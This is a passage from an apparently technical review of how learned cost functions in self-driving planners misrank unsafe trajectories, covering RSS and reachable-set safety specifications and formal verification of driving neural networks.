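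Progress is easier to learn than safety because it varies continuously. Suppose a scene has eight candidates, one of which collides. All 28 pairs of candidates probably differ in progress, but only the 7 pairs that include the colliding candidate differ in whether they collide. A scene without a colliding candidate has no such pairs. *FeasibleFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a learned ranker fitted differences in progress more readily than differences in safety, and could favour candidates that made more progress but were less safe.

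Scorers also make mistakes far from the boundary. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested its scorer on clear-cut pairs, in which one trajectory had a true score of at least 95 out of 100 and the other at most 50. The scorer ordered 94.72% of the pairs correctly and got about one in 19 wrong. More examples near the boundary may not correct these errors.

### Why choosing the lowest cost makes errors matter more

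A planner searches for the candidate trajectory with the lowest cost. A dangerous candidate can have the lowest cost because the scorer has underestimated it, so the search tends to find the scorer's errors more often than random selection would.

Suppose a scene has 50 unsafe candidates, and each has a 1% chance of receiving a lower cost than every safe candidate. If these events were independent, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate wins would be:

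1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, or 39.5%

A scorer that is right about each unsafe candidate 99% of the time would then choose an unsafe trajectory in two scenes out of five.

A learned cost can still prefer a colliding trajectory when the cost gap is large, because the gap compares averages. Suppose safe candidates have an average cost of 20 and unsafe ones 65.7, which gives the same gap of 45.7 as on nuScenes. If the unsafe costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, the lowest of 50 independent values will be about 2.25 standard deviations below their average, at roughly 20.7, which is close to the average safe cost. The lowest-cost safe candidate will usually be below that, so the planner may still choose well, but little of the gap remains.

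Independence is unrealistic, however, because all the candidates in a scene depend on the same camera images and the same network. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, it underestimates the cost of every trajectory through that spot. Nearly identical trajectories will also receive nearly identical costs, so 50 similar candidates are not 50 separate chances of an error. The chance of an unsafe choice would be 1% if all 50 errors always occurred together and 50% if no two ever did. The true figure can lie anywhere between these limits, and the error rate for single candidates cannot narrow the range, so a test has to count unsafe decisions rather than errors on single candidates.

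Shared errors also make replanning less useful. A car that replans a tenth of a second later sees almost the same scene, so its network may repeat the mistake. Independent errors would be more likely to disappear in the next plan.

Some experiments show signs of the selection effect. When Abouelazm and colleagues' planner chose the lowest-cost of its 512 samples, 0.13% of its nuScenes plans collided, compared with 0.07% when it blended similar low-cost samples. Blending makes the plan less dependent on one underestimated cost. When the network scored the blended trajectories again and the planner chose the one with the lowest cost, the rate rose to 0.15%. These rates correspond to roughly four to nine collisions, so the differences are only suggestive.

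Ang and colleagues tested different numbers of candidates and got average NAVSIM scores of 93.9 with 32, 94.5 with 64 and 94.4 with 96. Adding candidates beyond 64 no longer helped. More candidates give the planner more good options, but they also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake.

Training a trajectory generator to achieve high predicted scores is an even stronger search for trajectories that the scorer rates too highly. When Ang and colleagues updated the generator and scorer together, the NAVSIM score fell below 10. Their final method alternates between retraining the scorer on true results for the generator's current trajectories and then cautiously updating the generator. This method scored 94.5.

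### Attempts to reduce misranking

Researchers have tried to correct these errors with better training examples, with losses that compare safe and unsafe candidates, and with more cautious selection. Lower figures are better throughout this table:

| Change | Planner or source | What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the 32 worst candidates instead of the single worst | Abouelazm and colleagues | Collisions on nuScenes | 0.13% | 0.07% |
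| Add trajectories near the safety boundary | MeanFuser | Selections that break a major rule | 3.70% | 3.35% |
| Replay stored trajectories, including failures | Rao and colleagues | Selections that score zero | 2.03% | 2.15% |
| Compare unsafe candidates with nearby safe ones | *FPD-Drive* | Selections that collide or leave the road | 1.91% | 1.77% |
| The same, and raise underestimated safe candidates | *FPD-Drive* | Selections that collide or leave the road | 1.91% | 1.35% |
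| Compare pairs by total score, real data | Rao and colleagues | Selections that score zero | 1.86% | 2.15% |
| Compare pairs by total score, real and synthetic data | Rao and colleagues | Selections that score zero | 1.81% | 1.65% |
| Select relative to a human-like candidate | *FeasibleFlow* | Points lost for collisions and leaving the road, out of 100 | 5.22 | 4.57 |

Abouelazm and colleagues found that training on 32 hard negatives per scene (the candidates that the model gets most badly wrong) worked better than training on only the worst one. The difference was about four frames, though, and it reversed when they defined collisions by the single most likely prediction.

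Li, Zhang and colleagues created training examples near the boundary by moving the human trajectory sideways towards the road edge or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. Of the forward copies, one stops 0.5 metres short of the vehicle and three overlap it by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre. Adding the same number of random trajectories had little effect, so the position of the examples mattered more than their number.

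Most of MeanFuser's improvement came from staying on the road more often. The share of selected trajectories that failed the collision check fell only from 1.70% to 1.65%, a difference of about six scenes out of 12,146, which is within the variation between training runs. DiffusionDrive's collision score improved more, from 98.39 to 98.56, but the new examples still recovered only about an eighth of the points that better selection could have gained.

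**Comparing candidates with each other.** Unlike the max-margin losses, the training loss in *FPD-Drive* compares a highly ranked unsafe candidate directly with the nearest safe one:

loss = log(1 + exp(1 − *s*(safe) + *s*(unsafe)))

Here *s* is the network's raw safety score, before conversion to a probability. The loss is 1.31 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the safe candidate's score is higher by 3. A second term raises the scores of safe candidates when the network puts their chance of passing a safety check below 90%. Used separately, the two terms reduced unsafe selections by 0.14 and 0.02 percentage points, but together they reduced them by 0.56. They may reinforce each other, since one lowers the scores of dangerous candidates while the other raises the scores of safe ones. But the combined reduction is so much larger than the sum of the separate ones that it could also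 be partly chance. The planner still made an unsafe selection in 1.35% of the 12,146 scenes, or about 164.

Rao and colleagues' comparison loss made results worse with real data alone and better once they added synthetic scenes. The loss compares candidates' total scores, so pairs of safe candidates that differ only in progress also affect training. They trained each version only once, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

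**Cautious selection.** The planner in *FeasibleFlow* first identifies the candidate trajectory predicted to be closest to human driving. It then discards every candidate with lower predicted safety than that one and picks the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. This improved both progress and the combined safety score compared with always driving the human-like candidate. The safety gain came from staying on the road, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.2 to 97.9. The filter can let a colliding candidate through when the safety estimate is wrong, as can any limit on estimated risk.

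A scorer's accuracy also depends on where its candidates come from. Rao and colleagues trained one scorer on their planner's initial proposals and another on refined versions of them, then tested both scorers on both sets. These are the average NAVSIM scores of the trajectories they selected:

| | Initial proposals | Refined proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on initial proposals | 94.42 | 93.53 |
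| Scorer trained on refined proposals | 93.86 | 94.72 |

Each scorer did better on the kind of candidate it was trained on. The first scorer did worse on the refined proposals, even though those proposals were better on average. A misranking rate therefore applies only to the scorer and generator it was measured with, and engineers who change either have to measure it again.

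## What would a certificate of collision avoidance have to say?

Tests measure misranking in a sample of scenes, but a certificate would have to cover every scene in the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. No planner could meet a specification that the car never collides, because another driver can run into it even when it is standing still. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. If they steer into it, it cannot escape, and the only sure way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park.

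A usable specification must assume limits on what other road users may do. For example, it can require that the car never cause a collision, or that it stay out of any space others could lawfully occupy.

### Never causing a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. They started from five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

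RSS then needs an exact version of these rules for each type of scene. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each exact rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, and the proper response is a manoeuvre that provably avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition holds.

When one car follows another, the condition is a minimum distance. To derive it, suppose the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. In the worst case the following car speeds up during its whole response time, then brakes only at the lowest rate it can guarantee. Let *v* be the following car's speed, *u* the lead car's speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the following car's maximum acceleration, *b* its guaranteed braking and *B* the lead car's maximum braking. Then:

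following car's stopping distance = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

lead car's stopping distance = *u*² / 2*B*

safe distance = the first minus the second, or zero if that is negative

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². The following car needs 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 = 68.2 metres to stop and the lead car needs 25, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

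| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Following car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14 m |
| Following car can guarantee only 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 101 m |

A wrong assumption about braking can cause a collision. If the following car keeps a gap of 43 metres because it assumes the lead car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the following car can hit it at about 23 km/h.

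The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough if the lead car brakes harder than the follower, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the formula fails when the follower brakes harder, and adds a second formula for that case. With the braking rates in the example swapped, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars would touch partway through the manoeuvre unless they started at least 2.4 metres apart. The original proof excludes this case by assumption, but software could use the formula without checking that the assumption holds.

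The proof extends from one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey by induction. The car sets off only when the distance is safe. If the distance later becomes too short, the car makes the proper response until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula rules out a collision in the meantime. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that move continuously, to confirm that no collisions occur in a formal model of this rule. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

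### Never entering space that others could occupy

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) defines safety by the space other road users could occupy, not by who would be to blame for a collision. For each road user, the framework computes the reachable set, which contains every state (position, speed and so on) the road user could be in at a given moment. The occupancy set is the area of road the road user could then cover. A plan is safe if the area covered by the car never overlaps any occupancy set at the same moment.

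These sets grow quickly. If a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit Pek and colleagues used in their tests, its possible positions span 8 metres after one second, 32 after two and 71 after three. Soon no free road remains, so the researchers shrink the sets by assuming lawful behaviour: vehicles do not reverse in their lane, do not move into lanes for oncoming traffic and stop accelerating at a set maximum speed. With a maximum of 25 m/s, the span after three seconds falls from 71 metres to 48. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that driver and computes a larger set.

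The sets can rest on optimistic assumptions. For pedestrians, Pek and colleagues assumed a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing at the kerb would take 2.5 seconds to reach an ordinary walking speed of 1.5 m/s. People can reach that speed in about a second, so the pedestrian in the earlier example could leave the computed set and enter the car's path.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it relies on other drivers following common-sense rules. Their guarantee also depends on others driving lawfully, although it adapts when the car sees someone break a rule. Like RSS, their method uses safe following distances, in this case to decide whether a plan ends safely. Their formula gives 35 metres for the example above instead of RSS's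 43, because it does not account for the car accelerating during its response time.

### The condition on the cost

Both approaches classify candidate trajectories as safe or unsafe. A planner that picks the lowest cost always chooses a safe one if two things hold in every scene that the certificate covers:

1. At least one candidate is safe.
2. The cheapest safe candidate costs less than every unsafe candidate.

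Engineers can meet the first requirement, which applies to the generator, by always including the proper response, such as firm braking in the current lane, among the candidates. The second applies to the scorer and is weaker than requiring a perfect ranking, as cost B in the previous section illustrated.

Only the order of the costs matters. A network that gives a safe stop a cost of 0.001 and a collision a cost of 0.002 meets the condition, although neither number means anything by itself. Multiplying every total cost by 1,000, or applying any other function that always increases, leaves the choice unchanged. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) rescaled a formula-based safety score in this way, and the ranking of all 8,279 cases in an accident data set stayed the same. Rescaling only the collision term, rather than the total cost, can change the order, as raising its weight did in the pedestrian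 example.

Accuracy can still help establish the order. Suppose a reference cost function puts the lowest-cost safe candidate at least 5 units below every unsafe one. A network whose error is below 2.5 units on every candidate will then also give that safe candidate a lower cost than every unsafe one. A low *average* error does not guarantee this.

The condition is hardest to meet near the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* shifted the car's path sideways in small steps in a recorded collision from the same data set. A score based on time to collision jumped from maximum danger to none between two paths 2 centimetres apart. Engineers can avoid requiring such an abrupt reversal from the network by setting a margin, so that it only has to give at least one candidate with, say, half a metre of clearance a lower cost than every colliding one. The planner may then pick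 a candidate with only 10 centimetres of clearance, but it will not pick one that collides. However, the generator must supply a candidate with the full half metre in every scene.

If a planner blends or adjusts candidate trajectories, the certificate has to cover the final trajectory. For example, averaging a safe path to the left of an obstacle with a safe path to its right may produce a path that hits it.

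There are too many possible scenes to check the condition in each one. Pek and colleagues considered scenes with ten other road users and five lanes, each of which takes 63 numbers to describe. Even if each number had only 20 possible values, there would be 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², combinations. A proof therefore has to cover whole ranges of scenes at once. The next section discusses whether that is possible for a neural network.

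### A safe option after every step

A planner can crash even if every trajectory it chooses is collision-free within its planning horizon. Suppose a car at 20 m/s plans two seconds ahead, which is 40 metres at that speed, and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry blocks the road, keeping speed appears collision-free until the lorry is 40 metres away. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the lorry at about 32 km/h.

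The missing requirement is called recursive feasibility. If a safe candidate exists now and the car drives the first part of the one it selects, a safe candidate must also exist in the next planning cycle. So a candidate counts as safe only if it also leaves the car able to stay safe.

Pek and Althoff meet this requirement by attaching an emergency ending, called a fail-safe trajectory, to the first part of each plan. The ending must avoid other road users however they lawfully move, and bring the car into an "invariably safe" state, from which it can avoid collisions indefinitely. Such states include standing still in a permitted place and following at a safe distance.

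The proof is again by induction. The car begins at a standstill. In each cycle it either finds a new plan with a valid ending or continues the previous plan, whose ending already allowed for everything others could lawfully do. Either way, it still has a safe option in the next cycle.

A planner that generates new candidates each time and picks the one its cost function ranks best has no such memory. For the same argument to apply, the planner would have to keep the rest of its last safe plan as a candidate, and the cost function would have to rank that plan, or another safe one, above every unsafe candidate. A separate component can also enforce the rule while the car is driving, as a later section explains.

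### Errors in perception and control

The conditions so far refer to where other road users really are, but the planner has only estimates. If the errors have known limits, engineers can increase the safe distance to allow for them. In the example of two cars at 20 m/s, suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 1 metre and the lead car's measured speed by 1 m/s. The lead car may then be going at only 19 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance by 2.4 metres. The following car therefore has to keep a measured gap of about 47 metres instead of 43.

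More generally, a candidate must be safe in every scene that could have produced the car's measurements. These include scenes with objects the car has not detected, for which a margin on measured distance doesn't help. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view.

It is also doubtful that any error has a strict limit. Koopman and colleagues note that a run of very bad sensor readings always has some probability, however small. A hard bound on perception error is therefore a claim that larger errors are rare enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving and propose to reach that target with redundant sensing systems. If two systems each failed independently about once in 32,000 hours, they would fail together about once in a billion hours. But heavy fog or an unfamiliar object could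 make both fail at once, so their independence would need separate evidence.

The car also never follows its plan exactly. Pek and colleagues compute a reachable set for the car itself, which accounts for sensor noise, disturbances and the behaviour of the steering and speed controller, and check this set against the other road users' sets. The check works only while the car can brake and steer as well as the model assumes. Koopman and colleagues list conditions that reduce braking, including worn or overheated brakes, wet or icy surfaces, downhill slopes, and bends, where the tyres use some of their grip for turning.

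With these additions, the specification becomes:

> If the car is inside its operational design domain and starts in a safe state, the planner selects a safe candidate in every cycle, as long as other road users keep to the stated limits, perception errors stay within the stated bounds, and the car follows its plan within the stated tolerance. A candidate is safe if the part the car drives before replanning cannot lead to a collision and leaves the car with another safe candidate.

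### Are such rules too cautious?

A specification with pessimistic enough assumptions is easy to defend but useless on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the lead car might stop instantly, the following car has to treat every moving vehicle as a stationary obstacle, which would prevent normal traffic flow.

Koopman and colleagues calculated how widely the safe following distance varies for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more (*g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the lead car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If ice might reduce the following car's braking to 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres, so a car that always allowed for ice would be unusable in summer.

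Their answer is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove safety in each using numbers specific to that region. This makes the proofs usable, but the guarantee now depends on the car identifying its region correctly, which it may get wrong. The car could switch to the numbers for a more cautious region when the temperature nears freezing before a bridge, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the research.

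Allowing more kinds of evasive action also makes the rules less restrictive. Pek and Althoff accept a state as safe if the car could avoid the vehicle ahead by swerving into the next lane, provided that lane is free. If the car has to move 3.5 metres sideways, accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² and has a steering delay of 0.5 s, the required distance in the earlier example falls from 35 metres to about 13.

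*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, estimates the RSS limits on acceleration and braking from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles instead of fixing them in advance. This reduces needless caution, but it suits prediction better than certification, because the safe distance is meant to cover emergency stops, and a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still make one.

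### What if real drivers break the assumptions?

Human drivers often leave too little room between vehicles. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked recorded traffic against a formal safe distance that assumes a one-second reaction time. Drivers in the German recordings were too close about 8% of the time. In both the German and the Chinese recordings, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in American recordings fell short of a three-second following distance by about 10% on average.

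Few of these cut-ins end in a crash, since the driver in front rarely brakes hard. They matter for a certificate because the RSS proof assumes that nobody cuts in recklessly. When a driver pulls in 15 metres ahead of a car that needs a gap of 43, the safety condition is false from the start, and the proof no longer rules out a collision. Under RSS, the other driver is to blame, which may settle a liability claim but does not protect the passengers.

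Defenders of RSS can point to its fifth rule, which requires the car to avoid a crash if it can, whoever is at fault. Hasuo adds that no rule set will eliminate accidents while other road users ignore it, but that clear rules at least make it possible to tell who broke them. These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that the certificate covers only part of the danger. Koopman and colleagues give rarer examples in which the assumptions fail even though nobody drives badly, such as a boulder falling in front of the lead car or the lead car sliding backwards down an icy hill.

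Researchers also disagree about what a careful driver would do. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous encounters and replaces the tested car's reaction with that of a reference driver to see who was responsible. The main reference driver is a model that brakes harder as the danger grows and is linked to the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The paper describes this as closer to human driving than a switch between safe and unsafe, and uses RSS only as an additional check.

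### Who sets the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as the limit on the lead car's braking, because setting them means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Few regulators have done so, and the engineering association IEEE (2022) found only two such assumptions in regulation in its overview of the standard IEEE 2846. Germany lets a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the United Nations rules on lane keeping treat any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

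IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that developers must consider in a set of common scenes. When a car follows another vehicle, they must assume a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. When a pedestrian is crossing, their assumptions must include the pedestrian's maximum speed. The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves the values open. The values should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate.

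A status report by IEEE (2026) lists as additions both a guide to applying the assumptions (April 2025) and an amendment that covers more scenes and types of road user (May 2026). The working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Two companies can therefore follow it with different braking limits and obtain certificates that allow very different amounts of risk.

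## Can the network that computes the cost be formally verified?

When a network computes the cost, a proof that some safe candidate trajectory always has a lower cost than every unsafe one must account for the network's trained weights. This is possible in principle, because a trained network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and a program can compute bounds on its output. Researchers have done this for small networks and for narrow sets of inputs, but not yet for a full cost network that takes in camera images and ranks hundreds of trajectories.

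### Bounding the gap between two costs

Take a toy network with a single input, the speed *v* at which the car is closing on an obstacle. The bend in most such networks is the function ReLU(*x*), which equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the network compute two costs:

cost of the unsafe candidate = 0.5 + ReLU(*v*)

cost of the safe candidate = ReLU(*v* − 1)

The planner chooses correctly when the gap between them is positive:

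*D*(*v*) = 0.5 + ReLU(*v*) − ReLU(*v* − 1)

Suppose *v* can be anything from 2 to 6 m/s. Both ReLUs then have positive inputs, so *D* = 0.5 + *v* − (*v* − 1) = 1.5 at every speed in this range. A person can see this at once, but a program needs a method that also works when the formula has a million terms. The usual method is bound propagation, which starts from the input's range and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain the output.

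The simplest version, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each term. ReLU(*v*) lies between 2 and 6, and ReLU(*v* − 1) between 1 and 5, so *D* is at least 0.5 + 2 − 5 = −2.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything about the planner's choice, because it combines ReLU(*v*) at *v* = 2 with ReLU(*v* − 1) at *v* = 6, and *v* cannot have both values at once.

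Splitting the range reduces the problem. For *v* between 2 and 3, the same arithmetic gives 0.5 + 2 − 2 = 0.5. The pieces from 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 6 also give 0.5, so the gap is positive over the whole range. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, avoids most of the splitting by recording how each term depends on the input. It keeps ReLU(*v*) as *v* and ReLU(*v* − 1) as *v* − 1, so the two *v*'s cancel and the bound is exactly 1.5.

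| Method | Lower bound on *D* | Proves the right choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on the whole range | −2.5 | No |
| Interval arithmetic on four pieces | 0.5 | Yes |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 1.5 | Yes |

CROWN loses precision when a ReLU bends inside the range. Let *v* run from −1 to 3, where a negative speed means the car is moving away. The true minimum of *D* is now 0.5. CROWN encloses each bent function between two straight lines. The line above ReLU(*v* − 1) is (*v* + 1)/2, and the line below ReLU(*v*) can have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on *D* and a slope of ½ gives 0, so neither proves the gap is positive.

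Splitting once more, at *v* = 0, solves this. Below 0, both ReLUs are zero and *D* is 0.5. Above 0, the first ReLU equals *v*, the linear upper bound on the second becomes 2*v*/3, and *D* is at least 0.5 + *v*/3, which is never less than 0.5.

### Complete solvers

A complete solver uses this kind of splitting in a search that, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. It divides the problem into cases in which a particular ReLU is on or off. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear and the solver can find its minimum exactly. Some solvers pass the cases to general-purpose logic or optimization software. The fastest combine splitting with CROWN-style bounds and drop a whole branch of cases as soon as a bound proves it safe, a strategy called branch and bound.

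Verification is difficult because there can be too many cases to check. Fifty ReLUs that could each be on or off allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, and large networks have many thousands of ReLUs. Good bounds can eliminate most combinations early, but this isn't guaranteed for a given network. If the verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which isn't evidence that the network is safe or dangerous.

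Tool developers compare their programs in an annual competition, described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools took part in the final ranking. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. A selection of the competition's problem sets shows why no single number describes how large a network such tools can handle:

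| Problem set | Parameters in each network | What may vary in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Safety functions for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 quantities, over their whole range |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 quantities, over wide ranges |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera position, by for example 0.01 mm |
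| Photo classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 |

The tools did not solve every problem in these sets. In the table, the problems with networks of millions of parameters cover tiny changes to one image, while those that cover every situation a system could face use networks with a few thousand parameters.

Of these, ACAS Xu is the most similar to a network that computes a planner's cost. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes in five numbers that describe two aircraft, and gives a value to each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest value. The original verification took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds. Existing tools could therefore verify a planner with five candidates and a scene described by five numbers.

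The tools can also be wrong. Under the strictest scoring, three of the seven together gave 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a sampling tool whose proofs are not guaranteed to be correct, and none came from α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because processors round numbers differently. If two candidates have nearly equal costs, rounding on the car's computer may reverse their order, so a proof that the safe candidate has the lower cost should require a margin larger than any rounding error.

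### Steering networks in fog, darkness and low sun

The most relevant driving experiment used networks that steer instead of scoring trajectories. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four such networks in the CARLA driving simulator, two for a highway loop and two for an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and the other on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888. Each network took images from one front camera as input.

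To describe bad visibility to the verifier, the researchers rendered the same view twice from the same spot, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two:

image(*s*) = clear image + *s* × (foggy image − clear image), for *s* from 0 to 1

Fog changes every pixel, but the only unknown is its strength, *s*, so the verifier can cover all strengths of fog at once. It split the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each spot and applied CROWN to each piece. With only four pieces, the bound in one case was 1.07 times the limit, too loose to certify.

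The limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, so a centred car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. If the steering is off by a constant angle *δ* for *T* seconds, a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* drifts sideways by about:

drift = *v*²*T*²*δ* / (2*L*)

At a speed of 8.94 m/s (20 mph), with a wheelbase of 3.0 metres and *T* of 1.85 seconds, a drift of 0.67 metres corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle. The researchers compared this limit with the steering error averaged over the whole route, measuring error as the difference from the same network's steering on the clear image. They had first used the single worst image, but that test rejected networks that drove well, because a later error in the opposite direction often cancels a brief one.

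Each network also drove three laps in each condition:

| Road | Trained on | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
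| Arterial | All four conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The calculation agreed with the simulated driving in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial cases. No certified network left its lane. In the two mismatches, the calculation was stricter because it lets the strength of the fog or darkness vary from spot to spot, while the simulator applies one strength to the whole road. The researchers found specific patterns of varying strength that pushed the average error to about 1.2 times the limit, but no simulated lap could have contained them. The calculation covered 133 spots on the arterial. Even ten strengths at each spot would make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but the verifier covered them in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

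The main finding concerns the arterial network trained only on clear images. The errors below are fractions of the limit, so anything above 1 fails:

| Condition | Average error at full strength | Largest average error at any one strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at *s* = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at *s* = 0.60 |

An engineer who checked only the clear and the fully degraded images would have certified this network in both conditions. The network did worst in fog less than half as strong as the fog in the test. Driving tests can also miss such cases because testers usually pick the extremes.

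The network left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, although its average error there was well within the limit. Because these failures happened at full strength, a larger error at some intermediate strength cannot have caused them, but the use of an average may explain them. In 1.85 seconds the car travels about 17 metres, roughly the distance between two of the 133 spots, so a steering error in a single bend can take it out of its lane while barely changing the average for the lap. A car that has begun to drift also sees views that the calculation did not include. The certificates are sound proofs about average steering error, but they do not prove that the car stays in its lane. On the arterial, the one certified network used up its whole 0.67-metre margin in low sun, partly because the certificate measures only the change from clear-weather steering, and it already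 strayed by 0.40 metres in clear weather.

Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run driving tests with the networks at intermediate strengths. A blend of a clear and a foggy image may also differ from what a camera records in thin fog. They earlier tried a standard physical formula for fog, which produced convincing images, but the network reacted to them much more strongly than to the simulator's fog. The method could not be applied to rain because the simulator renders it with random variation.

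The value of 1.85 seconds is another weak point. It represents everything that happens between a steering error and its correction, and the researchers fitted it to highway laps in which the car began to leave its lane. The highway results hold for a wide range of values, but the largest fog error in the table exceeds the limit by only 1%, and a value of 1.83 seconds would bring it within the limit. The experiment also held the speed constant, omitted braking and verified nothing about other road users. It therefore shows that a verifier can handle a camera network with 100,000 ReLUs, but it does not address collision avoidance.

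### Verifying a small controller in place of the planner

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit of verification at a few hundred neurons, far below the 101,888 ReLUs of the largest steering network. The two figures describe different tasks. Ghalan and colleagues bounded the network's output once for each image, with one unknown number, and represented the car's response by a single constant. Nath and colleagues calculated where a robot could be after each of 100 control steps. At each step the network's output moves the robot, and the new position becomes the network's next input.

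This feedback makes small imprecisions grow. If each step enlarged the computed range of positions by 5% more than necessary, the range after 100 steps would be about 130 times too wide (1.05¹⁰⁰). In one of their tests, a planning network with three layers of 256 neurons kept the robot's actual paths close together, but the computed range grew without limit. A larger network can control the robot better and still be harder to certify.

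One solution is to leave the large planner unverified and certify a small network that follows its plans. The planner, which may have millions of parameters, proposes a path, and a tracking controller with as few as 16 neurons steers the robot along it. For a fixed path, the verifier computes a reachable set for each moment, covering all starting positions in a given region and all disturbances up to a given size. If none of these sets touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal, the robot will complete that path safely.

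A library stores the paths that passed this check. At runtime, the planner proposes a path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. In a simulation with a small drone, 78.5% of one planner's paths were safe when the drone executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the tracking controller followed them. The certified paths were safe from every starting point in the region. With a general vision-language model as the planner, only 16% of 50 trials were safe without certification.

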